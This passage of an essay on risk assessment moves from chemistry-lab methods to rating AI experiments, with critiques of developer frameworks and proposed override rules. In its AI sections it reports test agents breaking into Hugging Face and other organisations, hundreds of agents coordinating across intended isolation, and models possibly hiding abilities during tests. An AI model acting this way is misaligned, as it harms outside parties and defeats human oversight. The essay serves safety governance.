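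Klane's techniques help more here than arithmetic does. In a "premortem", the group assumes that the experiment has killed someone and asks what caused it. Because the group takes the death as given, nobody can dismiss a possible cause as too unlikely. One of his cases is Karen Wetterhahn, an expert on toxic metals who died after relying on latex gloves that did not protect her. A simulation that assumed the gloves worked would not have predicted her death, but a colleague asked to explain it in a premortem might have thought to test the gloves.

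Value judgements also remain. The totals in the simulation depend on treating one death as equal to 10,000 cuts. *Notes on risk assessment, I*, a set of university course notes, explains that a measure of loss is most useful when the losses from several events can be added to give the total. The notes also show how including people's "sense of outrage" can change which policy looks best. Many people are more outraged by the death of a student who wasn't warned than by the death of a researcher who chose the risk, and a single harm value for death can't reflect this difference.

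The student can avoid part of the problem by giving separate results for each kind of harm, as Goerlandt and Reniers recommend for injuries, money and the environment. A head of department can understand "a 1 in 80 chance of an explosion this year" without a value assigned to the harm.

### Numbers for an experiment nobody has run

Laboratory staff often object to numerical estimates because they have no data for a new experiment, but this is just as much a problem for a matrix. A student with no idea of the likelihood has no better reason to tick "rare" than to write 1 in 20,000. A numerical range at least shows the uncertainty.

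A more serious philosophical objection is that the simulation picks a probability at random, so it uses a probability of a probability. Goerlandt and Reniers report that many researchers consider this meaningless. The idea makes reasonable sense for 100 runs of the same procedure, because the procedure would have some accident rate over a very long series of runs and the student is unsure what that rate is. A single run has no such series, so the range matters only through its average. For the explosion that average is about 1 in 7,500, and the student can use that one figure.

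An estimate like this is easier to make in parts. For an explosion, the heater has to overshoot, the overshoot has to start a runaway reaction, and the glass has to burst while the student is close. If the student puts these at 1 in 20, 1 in 50 and 1 in 20, the product is 1 in 20,000. The student can test the first figure with an oil bath, ask a specialist about the second, and lower the third by standing further away. The result can mislead, because it covers only one route to an explosion.

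The department can then test the people who make the estimates by asking each of them for 90% ranges on ten quantities that someone can look up, such as how many fires the university recorded last year. A good estimator's ranges should contain about nine of the ten answers. Someone whose ranges contain the answer only half the time would get nine or more about once in 100 attempts, so even a short test exposes serious overconfidence. If a person does badly, the department has good reason to widen that person's ranges, though doing well on such questions doesn't prove that someone can judge explosion risks.

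Experience should also correct the estimates, but Krisper points out that years can pass between an assessment and an accident, and by then the assessors may have left. This problem affects both numbers and matrices. Near misses give faster feedback, though they can prove a number wrong much more easily than a word like "unlikely". If the student predicted one overshoot in 20 runs and has seen six in the first 30, the prediction was almost certainly too low, because if it were right, six or more would occur only about three times in 1,000.

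Most of the benefit probably comes in the first hour or two, when the student writes down the ranges and finds that the explosion is both the largest risk and the least understood. The simulation adds the combined risk and a comparison with the tolerated level, which matter more when there are many hazards or several possible sets of precautions. Pickering and Cowley argue for moving effort from rating risks to controlling them. The student would gain more from an afternoon testing whether the reaction works with a tenth of the material than from one deciding whether it explodes once in 10,000 runs or once in 20,000.

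### Recording the strength of the evidence

A range shows how unsure the student is, but not why. Terje Aven, a risk researcher at the University of Stavanger, thinks an assessment should describe both a probability and the knowledge behind it. Aven's *Representing and expressing uncertainties and risk in a scientific context* counts food as safe only if harm is sufficiently improbable and the knowledge supporting that judgement is sufficiently strong. His slides on offshore safety point out that an accident may have the same small probability by day and by night, but people know less about the conditions at night.

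*Improving risk characterisations in practical situations by highlighting knowledge aspects* (Aven, 2017) adds this information to the matrix, along with a ranking of the assumptions and a search for possible surprises. An earlier scheme by Flage and Aven tests whether the assumptions are reasonable, whether there is plenty of reliable data, whether experts agree, and whether they understand the process well. Uncertainty is low if the evidence passes all four tests and high if it fails one or more.

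Goerlandt and Reniers found a flaw in this scheme. A hazard whose evidence fails only one test should count as high uncertainty, but it also seems to fit the medium level, which covers anything between the two extremes. A later version calls uncertainty high only if the evidence fails all four tests. That removes the ambiguity, but 14 of the 16 possible combinations then count as medium, so the rating gives a reviewer very little information.

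They suggest rating each kind of evidence separately and leaving the overall judgement to whoever makes the decision. For the likelihoods in the worked example, the ratings might look like this:

| Evidence | Cut (A) | Fire (B) | Explosion (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Strong: years of first-aid records | Medium: a few fires in similar work | Weak: no earlier runs |
| Models | Not used | Not used | Medium: a heat calculation, tested only on small amounts |
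| Expert judgement | Strong: colleagues agree | Strong: colleagues agree | Weak: most colleagues would give another figure |
| Assumptions | Strong | Medium: the fume hood works | Weak: the thermometer shows the hottest part of the mixture |

Goerlandt and Reniers call a judgement strong if more than 75% of peers support it and weak if fewer than 25% do. These cut-offs suit a large field better than a group of four chemists. The ratings also add another set of categories for people to disagree about, and the student has a reason to rate the evidence generously. Still, the column for the explosion gives a safety officer specific things to ask for, such as a second thermometer.

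There is little evidence that this improves decisions. Thekdi and Aven (2025), in *Evaluating risk analyst views on uncertainty and knowledge aspects*, asked risk analysts which kinds of risk statement they found most informative, trustworthy and justified. Such a survey can show which statements analysts prefer, but not whether using those statements prevents accidents.

### Which experiments justify which method

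The following rule of thumb is the author's inference from the evidence above. Nobody has tested it, and its times are guesses. Like the override rules for rare disasters, it depends mainly on the worst credible outcome.

| Worst credible outcome | Method | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| An injury that first aid or a doctor can treat, in familiar work | A checklist, or a matrix with added ratings | Minutes |
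| A serious injury, or familiar work done hundreds of times a year | Ranges on a logarithmic diagram, with a note on the evidence | One or two hours |
| A death or permanent disability in the room | The same, plus a premortem and a second independent estimate; a simulation if several hazards could kill | Half a day to two days |
| Deaths outside the room | A full quantitative analysis by people with no stake in the work, checked against a limit set beforehand | Weeks |

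At any level, a cheap precaution that obviously helps, such as the thick gloves, doesn't need an analysis first. The student's experiment belongs in the third row because of the explosion, and would move to the fourth once someone noticed the gas tank. In the fourth row, a low probability estimate based on weak evidence shouldn't be enough for approval. The laboratory should first move the tank or the experiment.

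## Classifying AI experiments with a risk matrix

Companies that build AI models also have to decide which experiments may start, and they run far more experiments than a chemistry department does. These include training runs, in which a model learns from data or by practising tasks, and tests, in which researchers give a model a task and record what it does. Many tests now use agents, which are models that work through many steps on their own, such as running code or browsing the web.

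AI experiments can harm people outside the company running them. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during its own tests. A reviewer rating the next test can draw on these incidents and a few published scoring schemes.

### Rating a model or rating an experiment

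Most of these schemes help a company decide whether to release a model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI doesn't deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model at the Critical level also needs safeguards during development, even if nobody plans to release it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers externally deployed models. It covers internal models only in some cases where the risk comes from a model getting around human oversight.

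A capability level describes the model, so it doesn't change with the experiment. A model rated Critical keeps that rating whether it runs on a sealed computer or has live internet access, although an accident is far more likely to reach outsiders with internet access.

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, make the related criticism that developers use capability as a stand-in for risk instead of stating how likely and severe the harm is. Industries with longer records set their limits as probabilities. US aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing at most once in a billion flight-hours, and in the UK nuclear industry a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable.

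AI developers rarely state such limits. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) gives Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta 0% each for expressing the risk they would tolerate as a probability multiplied by a severity, and gives xAI 50%. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 developers' published frameworks against 65 criteria. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they relied on words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. A company may do more in private than its framework promises, but without a limit on tolerable risk, nobody can say which cells of a matrix should stop an experiment.

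No AI developer seems to have published a risk matrix for experiments, but developers do sort their experiments by risk. In August 2026 Anthropic said it had paused its "higher-risk" training environments for several weeks, so somebody there must have decided which ones were higher-risk. A training environment is a simulated setting in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards. OpenAI wrote in the same month that it adapts its safeguards to each model's capabilities, its operating environment and the level of risk. Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused the use of its most advanced models in research runs that could execute code.

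These decisions involve the same facts that would be recorded on a laboratory hazard form, but an outsider couldn't use them to rate a new test. Ziosi and colleagues cite researchers who suspect that companies may largely lack governance for models they use only internally. That may change, because a California law now requires large developers to publish frameworks that cover internal use, according to Stelling and colleagues.

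### Nvidia's score from 1 to 64

The chip maker Nvidia does publish a numerical score, although for AI products and not for experiments. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, give each hazard points on five factors:

| Factor | Fewest points | Middle | Most points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Very low probability (1) | Low (2), medium (3) | High probability (4) |
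| Duration | Transient (0.5) | Intermittent (1) | Permanent (2) |
| Speed of onset | Gradual (0.5) | Rapid (1) | Instantaneous (2) |
| Detectability | Easily detectable (0.5) | Hard to detect (1) | Latent fault (2) |
| Predictability | Localised (0.5) | Uniform (1) | Random (2) |

The score is frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability), and it ranges from 1 to 64. The points are ordinal, so if "very low" meant 1 in 10,000 and "high" meant 1 in 10, a thousandfold difference in probability would appear as a fourfold difference in points.

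The formula also has no factor for the size of the harm. Severity depends on how long the harm lasts and how quickly it starts, not on how many people it affects. Suppose an agent sometimes permanently deletes a researcher's notes and nobody notices until much later. With medium frequency, the score is 3 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 1) = 36. Suppose another agent could, with very low probability, destroy a hospital's patient records. Staff would notice at once and the damage would stay in one place, so the score is 1 × (2 + 2) × (0.5 + 0.5) = 4. The lost notes score nine times higher, though few people would consider them nine times the risk.

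Part of the gap comes from detectability. Nvidia's formula lowers the score for any hazard that is easy to detect, even when it is too late to prevent the harm. This makes sense for a fault that someone can catch before it does damage, such as a worn engine part, but an agent's unwanted email can't be unsent, however easy it is to find in the log. A form for experiments should therefore record how long it takes to stop the agent after an alert and how much the agent could do in that time.

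Simkin and colleagues illustrate the method with a model that could spread disinformation. They score the risk at 49 before precautions and 5 after. The published points can't produce 49 (the nearest possible score is 48), and the figures may only be placeholders in a template. The three precautions listed are blocking toxic prompts, limiting the rate of requests and watermarking the output. They can reduce the score from 48 to 5 only if blocking prompts lowers the frequency from "high" to "very low", so a reviewer should ask for evidence that it does.

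They acknowledge that the exact score of a single risk offers little insight, and recommend comparing scores across models and types of risk. The hospital example suggests that these comparisons are no more reliable than the individual scores.

Nvidia also has a simpler rating that it applies first. A product gets a level from 1 to 5 for each of its intended use, capabilities and autonomy, and its overall level is the highest of the three. An agent that acts without a user's approval is therefore at level 5, regardless of its other two ratings. Level 4 needs approval from the head of a business unit, and level 5 from an independent committee. Ordinary precautions don't lower the level, though restricting what the product can be used for may. This is much closer to an override rule than to a matrix, and it doesn't require anyone to estimate a probability.

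For a company developing frontier models, however, the rule would put every test of those models in the same class. Nvidia counts any frontier model (one more capable than the most advanced existing models) as level 5, so the committee would have to review a simple spelling quiz as well as a test of an agent with a live internet connection. Nvidia says it isn't developing frontier models, which makes the rule easier for it to follow.

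### A matrix with 54 cells

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) starts from methods used in nuclear power and aerospace. Assessors go through a list of a system's capabilities, knowledge and connections to the outside world, and write a chain of events for each way the system could cause harm. They estimate the probability of each link given the one before. In a simple chain, they multiply the chance that the system has a dangerous capability by the chance that someone misuses it and by the chance that the misuse does harm.

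The result goes into a table with six severity levels, from marginal harm to global catastrophe, and nine likelihood levels, from odds between 1:1 and 1:10 down to below one in a trillion. Each of the 54 cells has a risk level from 0 to 9. Wisakanto and colleagues call this table "a standardized risk matrix".

It avoids some of the faults of the student's matrix. For instance, its scales go far enough to rate the explosion and the toxic cloud differently. Some compression remains because seven likelihood bands cover the eleven factors of ten between 1 in 10 and one in a trillion, which makes at least some bands wider than tenfold.

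When assessors disagree, they make independent estimates, compare their reasons, and enter the highest estimate that survives the discussion in the table. This protects against underestimating a catastrophe, but it inflates scores when people use it to sort many ordinary hazards. If raters' scores varied as much as the Melbourne water engineers' did and the raters didn't discuss them, the highest of four scores for a routine pipe replacement would typically be about 50% above the average.

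The overall result is also the highest risk level of any scenario. As with the student's twenty low hazards, it can't show when many small risks add up to a large one. Wisakanto and colleagues partly make up for this with a second table that counts the scenarios in each cell.

The method comes as a spreadsheet that is still in initial user testing. It rates an AI system over a chosen period, and working through its list of hazards for every test would take far too long. A company could instead use it once for a class of experiments, such as all agent tests with internet access, and then check whether each new test belongs to that class.

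Other proposals are similar but simpler. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) recommends numerical estimates for risks that can be modeled, and written scenarios where the numbers would be too uncertain. It also recommends that developers reclassify systems at set points in their development. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI accepts a matrix in words ("probability: unlikely" and "impact: high") or in numbers, with a percentage range and a range of damage in euros. A matrix in words leaves each reader to decide what "unlikely" means.

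### Rating an agent test with live internet

Suppose a group at an AI company wants to run an agent on 122 tasks with live internet access, and has to fill in a form like the chemistry student's. The group has a better starting point for estimating likelihood than the student had, because in August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. That is 8.2% of runs, though with so few runs the true rate could be from about 4% to 15%.

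The chemistry laboratory's severity scale doesn't suit an agent, so the group invents another:

| Rating | Worst effect of the agent's action |
|---|---|
| 5 | Failure of a service that people's lives depend on, or anything worse |
| 4 | Break-ins at many organisations |
| 3 | A break-in at one outside organisation |
| 2 | Contact with an outside system that leaves no lasting damage |
| 1 | Damage only to the test's own files |

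As with the needle prick and the infection, the group has to rate an unsanctioned action and its possible consequences separately. Suppose that most such actions are minor contacts, at severity 2, and that 1 in 100 leads to a break-in. Both assumptions are invented and aren't findings from the institute's test. With the student's likelihood bands and colours, the ratings are:

| Event | Unit | Probability | Likelihood × severity | Colour |
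|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor contact | One run | 8% | 4 × 2 = 8 | Yellow |
| Minor contact | 122 runs | More than 99.9% | 5 × 2 = 10 | Yellow |
| Break-in | One run | 0.08% | 2 × 3 = 6 | Yellow |
| Break-in | 122 runs | 9.5% | 4 × 3 = 12 | Yellow |

If each run independently has a 10 in 122 chance of an unsanctioned action, the chance that all 122 runs avoid one is about 1 in 34,000. On the scale by Wisakanto and colleagues, a single run falls just short of the top likelihood level, and the whole batch belongs in it.

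Every row is yellow, which seems too lenient for the last one, because a company that ran ten such batches a week would expect about one break-in a week. The colours came from a laboratory where one student does a hundred runs a year, so a company that does a hundred runs in a morning can't use them without changing the unit.

The 1 in 100 is the weakest number in the table, because the count of unsanctioned actions doesn't help to estimate it. Even if none of the 122 runs had included a break-in, the true rate could be as high as 2.4% per run with 95% confidence. That is about 30 times the figure in the table. It would make a break-in during a batch almost certain and turn the last row red.

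The estimate also depends on safeguards. The institute's testers had switched off the classifiers, programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous ones. A group could reasonably lower the estimate if it leaves its classifiers on, but not if it switches them off, as researchers may do to find out what a model is capable of. If the classifiers stopped nine unsanctioned actions in ten, the rate would fall to 0.8% per run, but the chance of at least one such action in 122 runs would still be 63%.

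Finally, runs can be compared only if they are of similar length, and agents' tasks keep getting longer, while a student's hundredth run takes about as long as the first. OpenAI wrote in July 2026, after incidents with a model built for long tasks, that tests should match the length of the runs in real use. If the chance of an unsanctioned action per hour stays the same, a rate of 8% per run rises to 57% when the runs are ten times as long.

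### When runs are not independent

The near-certainty of an incident over 122 runs assumes that the runs are independent. The Hugging Face attack shows that this assumption can fail. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. It also found that the agents had exchanged tens of thousands of messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. The messages are better evidence that the agents influenced one another than the number that took part, since 1,200 independent agents with a 58% chance each would give about the same total.

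This means that the 1,200 agents provided something closer to one observation than to 1,200. The test gives little information about how often such an attack would happen, but a good deal about how large it can be. A reviewer also can't base the severity rating on a single agent's behaviour, because hundreds of agents working on one target can presumably do things that none of them could do alone.

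Shared equipment also links the risks of different runs. In Anthropic's tests, some of which dated back to April, the isolation the testers relied on was missing because someone had misconfigured the tests. Suppose the group now moves its test to a sealed network and rates the risk again. There is a 1 in 200 chance that the network is misconfigured, and if it is, every run in the batch has internet access and 8.2% of them use it for something unsanctioned.

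| | If runs were independent | With one network for the whole batch |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an outside action per run | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| Chance of at least one in 122 runs | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| Likelihood rating for the batch | 4 | 3 |
| Outside actions when it happens | Usually 1 | About 10 |

A reviewer who assumes the failures are independent overestimates the chance of an incident about tenfold and underestimates its size by the same factor. The expected number of outside actions is the same either way, but the remedy differs. Ten separate leaks are a reason to improve the model's behaviour, whereas somebody can catch a single wrong setting by checking the network before the batch starts.

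The second rating on the group's form would depend entirely on the sealed network, much as the chemistry laboratory's rating depended on a cut-off that nobody had tested. The AI group can check its network more quickly than a laboratory can test a cut-off. Someone tries to reach a harmless outside address from inside the test, and if the attempt succeeds, the network isn't sealed. The check takes seconds, so a program could run it before every batch.

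### What AI makes worse

Most of the faults of laboratory matrices also affect AI experiments, including range compression and ratings by people who want the experiment to go ahead. Likelihood and severity are still negatively correlated within a single test, where minor contacts are common and disasters rare. Across models, they may instead rise together, because a more capable model could both act out of bounds more often and do more damage when it does. If so, a matrix would rank models better than it ranks the hazards of one test.

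Open-ended severity is a bigger problem for AI experiments than for chemistry. The amount of solvent in the flask limits the size of the student's fire, and a reviewer can read that limit off the bottle's label. An agent with internet access has no comparable limit, which is why the top category of the invented scale ends in "or anything worse". Wisakanto and colleagues draw the same contrast with rockets, which can fail catastrophically but only within well-understood bounds.

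Chemists have several generations of experience with heated solvents, but the published records of AI agents breaking out of tests cover only a few months of 2026 and include only incidents that somebody noticed and disclosed.

Counts of unsanctioned actions also go out of date, because each describes one model with one set of tools, whereas glassware breaks at about the same rate as it did in 1950. A new model may behave better or be able to do things the old one couldn't. Stelling and colleagues add that advanced models might hide dangerous abilities during tests, which would make a low count weaker evidence of safety than it seems. A reviewer should therefore record the model and its tools beside every count, and treat the count as a weak guide once either changes.

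Comparing a new test with last month's doesn't solve this. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers often measure risk against a moving baseline, such as their own previous model or a competitor's. If each month's tests are "only slightly riskier" than the last, say by 10%, the risk roughly triples in a year, though no single month's increase looks alarming.

### What AI makes easier

Agent runs are easy to repeat and count. At 100 runs a year, the chemistry student would need 600 years without an explosion to show that explosions are rarer than 1 in 20,000. An AI company can run an agent 3,000 times in a copy of the real environment, and if no run includes a break-in attempt, it can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. For frequent, minor events, the group can measure the likelihood instead of debating whether to score it 3 or 4.

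Counting failures in a copy of the agent's environment isn't a practical way to show that the worst outcomes are rare enough. If a company accepted the UK nuclear limit, a 1 in 10,000 chance of a death per year, across a million agent runs a year, each run could carry a risk of only 1 in 10 billion. Showing that would take 30 billion test runs without a failure. The copy must also be realistic enough that the agent behaves in it as it would on the real internet.

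Because AI experiments are cheap to run, a company could do enough runs to check whether its matrix works. This is hard to do for chemistry laboratories, where serious accidents are so rare that a study would need centuries of departmental records. If yellow experiments have unsanctioned actions in 2% of runs and green ones in 1%, about 2,300 runs of each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The runs would need to come from many different experiments, since agents in the same batch aren't independent. A company could do this check with logs it already keeps, though none seems to have published the results.

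### Safety cases for training runs

For the most dangerous experiments, some people want a written argument instead of a score. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments, and OpenAI called for safety cases in September 2026. That month, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) also described a mandatory test of a model's alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developers intend) before wider use inside the company, and stronger isolation for research work.

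According to Stelling and colleagues, safety cases for advanced AI usually rest on the argument that the model lacks dangerous abilities, that precautions would prevent harm even if it had them, or that it is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. The group running the agent test can hardly argue that its agent lacks dangerous abilities if similar agents have already broken into real systems. It also can't easily argue that the agent is unlikely to attempt harm, because agents took unsanctioned actions in 8% of comparable runs. Its case therefore depends on the isolation, the classifiers and someone's ability to stop the agent in time. A reviewer can tell from this argument what to test, but not from a score of 12.

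Safety cases are harder to make for training runs, because the model changes during the experiment and a case written at the start no longer describes the model at the end. One option is to write the case in stages. The company could pause training at intervals and give the current version 300 test runs. If no unsanctioned action occurs in those runs, the rate of such actions is below 1% with 95% confidence. If the number of unsanctioned actions rises, the safety case fails and training stays paused.

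In August 2026, OpenAI said its largest planned training run would remain on hold while it did smaller ones to assess the model's behaviour, check its safeguards and gather evidence, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. A chemist who first tries a reaction with a tenth of the material is using the same approach. In both fields, it can miss problems that appear only at full size. A small batch of chemicals sheds heat more easily than a large one, and Wisakanto and colleagues note that tests of AI typically miss behaviour that emerges only at scale.

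Ziosi and colleagues doubt that safety cases suit a technology that changes as fast as AI. Engineers designed them for mature systems, and they work less well when risks are numerous, vague or hard to model. No safety case can rule out a hazard that nobody has thought of, so a long, careful document could create false confidence. A matrix has the same weakness, but people are probably less inclined to trust a one-digit score than a long document.

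A company also can't write a safety case for every run. It could write one for a class of runs, such as coding tasks with a particular model on a sealed network, and approve each run that clearly belongs to that class, much as the University of Hong Kong does with its codes of practice.

### A quick sort with rules on top

The best argument for using a risk matrix in AI research is the number of experiments to review. Suppose a company's researchers propose 5,000 experiments a month. At 20 minutes each, careful review would take about 1,700 hours, the full-time work of ten people. A matrix that takes two minutes per experiment would need only one person, and a program could fill in part of the form from the logs of earlier runs. The other nine reviewers could then focus on the few hundred experiments that need careful review.

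A fast sort makes mistakes, and the mistakes that matter are dangerous experiments rated green. Override rules can catch many of them. The following triggers come from the incidents and counts of 2026, and nobody has tested them as a set:

| Trigger | Reason | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can run code and reach the live internet | Harm to outsiders has no clear limit | A second reviewer, and someone on watch who can stop the run |
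| The low rating depends on isolation | The isolation was absent in Anthropic's tests | A program tries to get out before each batch |
| Researchers have switched off classifiers | The model is without a safeguard it would normally have | A written reason and a smaller first batch |
| Many agents run at once | About 700 agents joined one attack | One rating for the whole group, based on the worst it could do together |
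| The model is new, or the runs are longer than before | Earlier counts may not apply | A trial in a copy of the environment |

These are all facts about the set-up, so a program can check most of them and a researcher keen to run the experiment can't dispute them. That is their main advantage over a label such as "higher-risk", which requires judgement. OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face attack had a trigger of this kind, since it is easy to check whether a run can execute code.

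An override can also apply while an experiment is running. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI halts a process flagged by its monitoring unless someone confirms within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Uncertainty therefore stops the process, whereas on a matrix it often lowers the risk score, because a hazard that nobody has seen tends to get a likelihood of 1. Thirty minutes may still be too long if an agent that acts within seconds keeps running during the investigation.

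The triggers could also flag too many experiments. If most of the 5,000 experiments involve agents with internet access, most of them would go to a second reviewer and the company would again need ten people. The company can check this in advance by applying the triggers to last month's experiments. If they flag more than the reviewers can handle, restricting internet access to a short list of sites would probably be better than loosening the rule, because it also reduces the risk.

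The company should also check the experiments that got through. Suppose 4,000 of the 5,000 are green and trigger no rule, and reviewers pick 100 of them at random each month for a full assessment. If they find none that should have been stopped, they can be 95% confident that the true share is below 3%. That could still mean almost 120 dangerous experiments a month, so one clean sample is weak evidence of safety. After a year of clean samples, the limit falls to 0.25%, or ten a month, provided that the models haven't changed much over that year.
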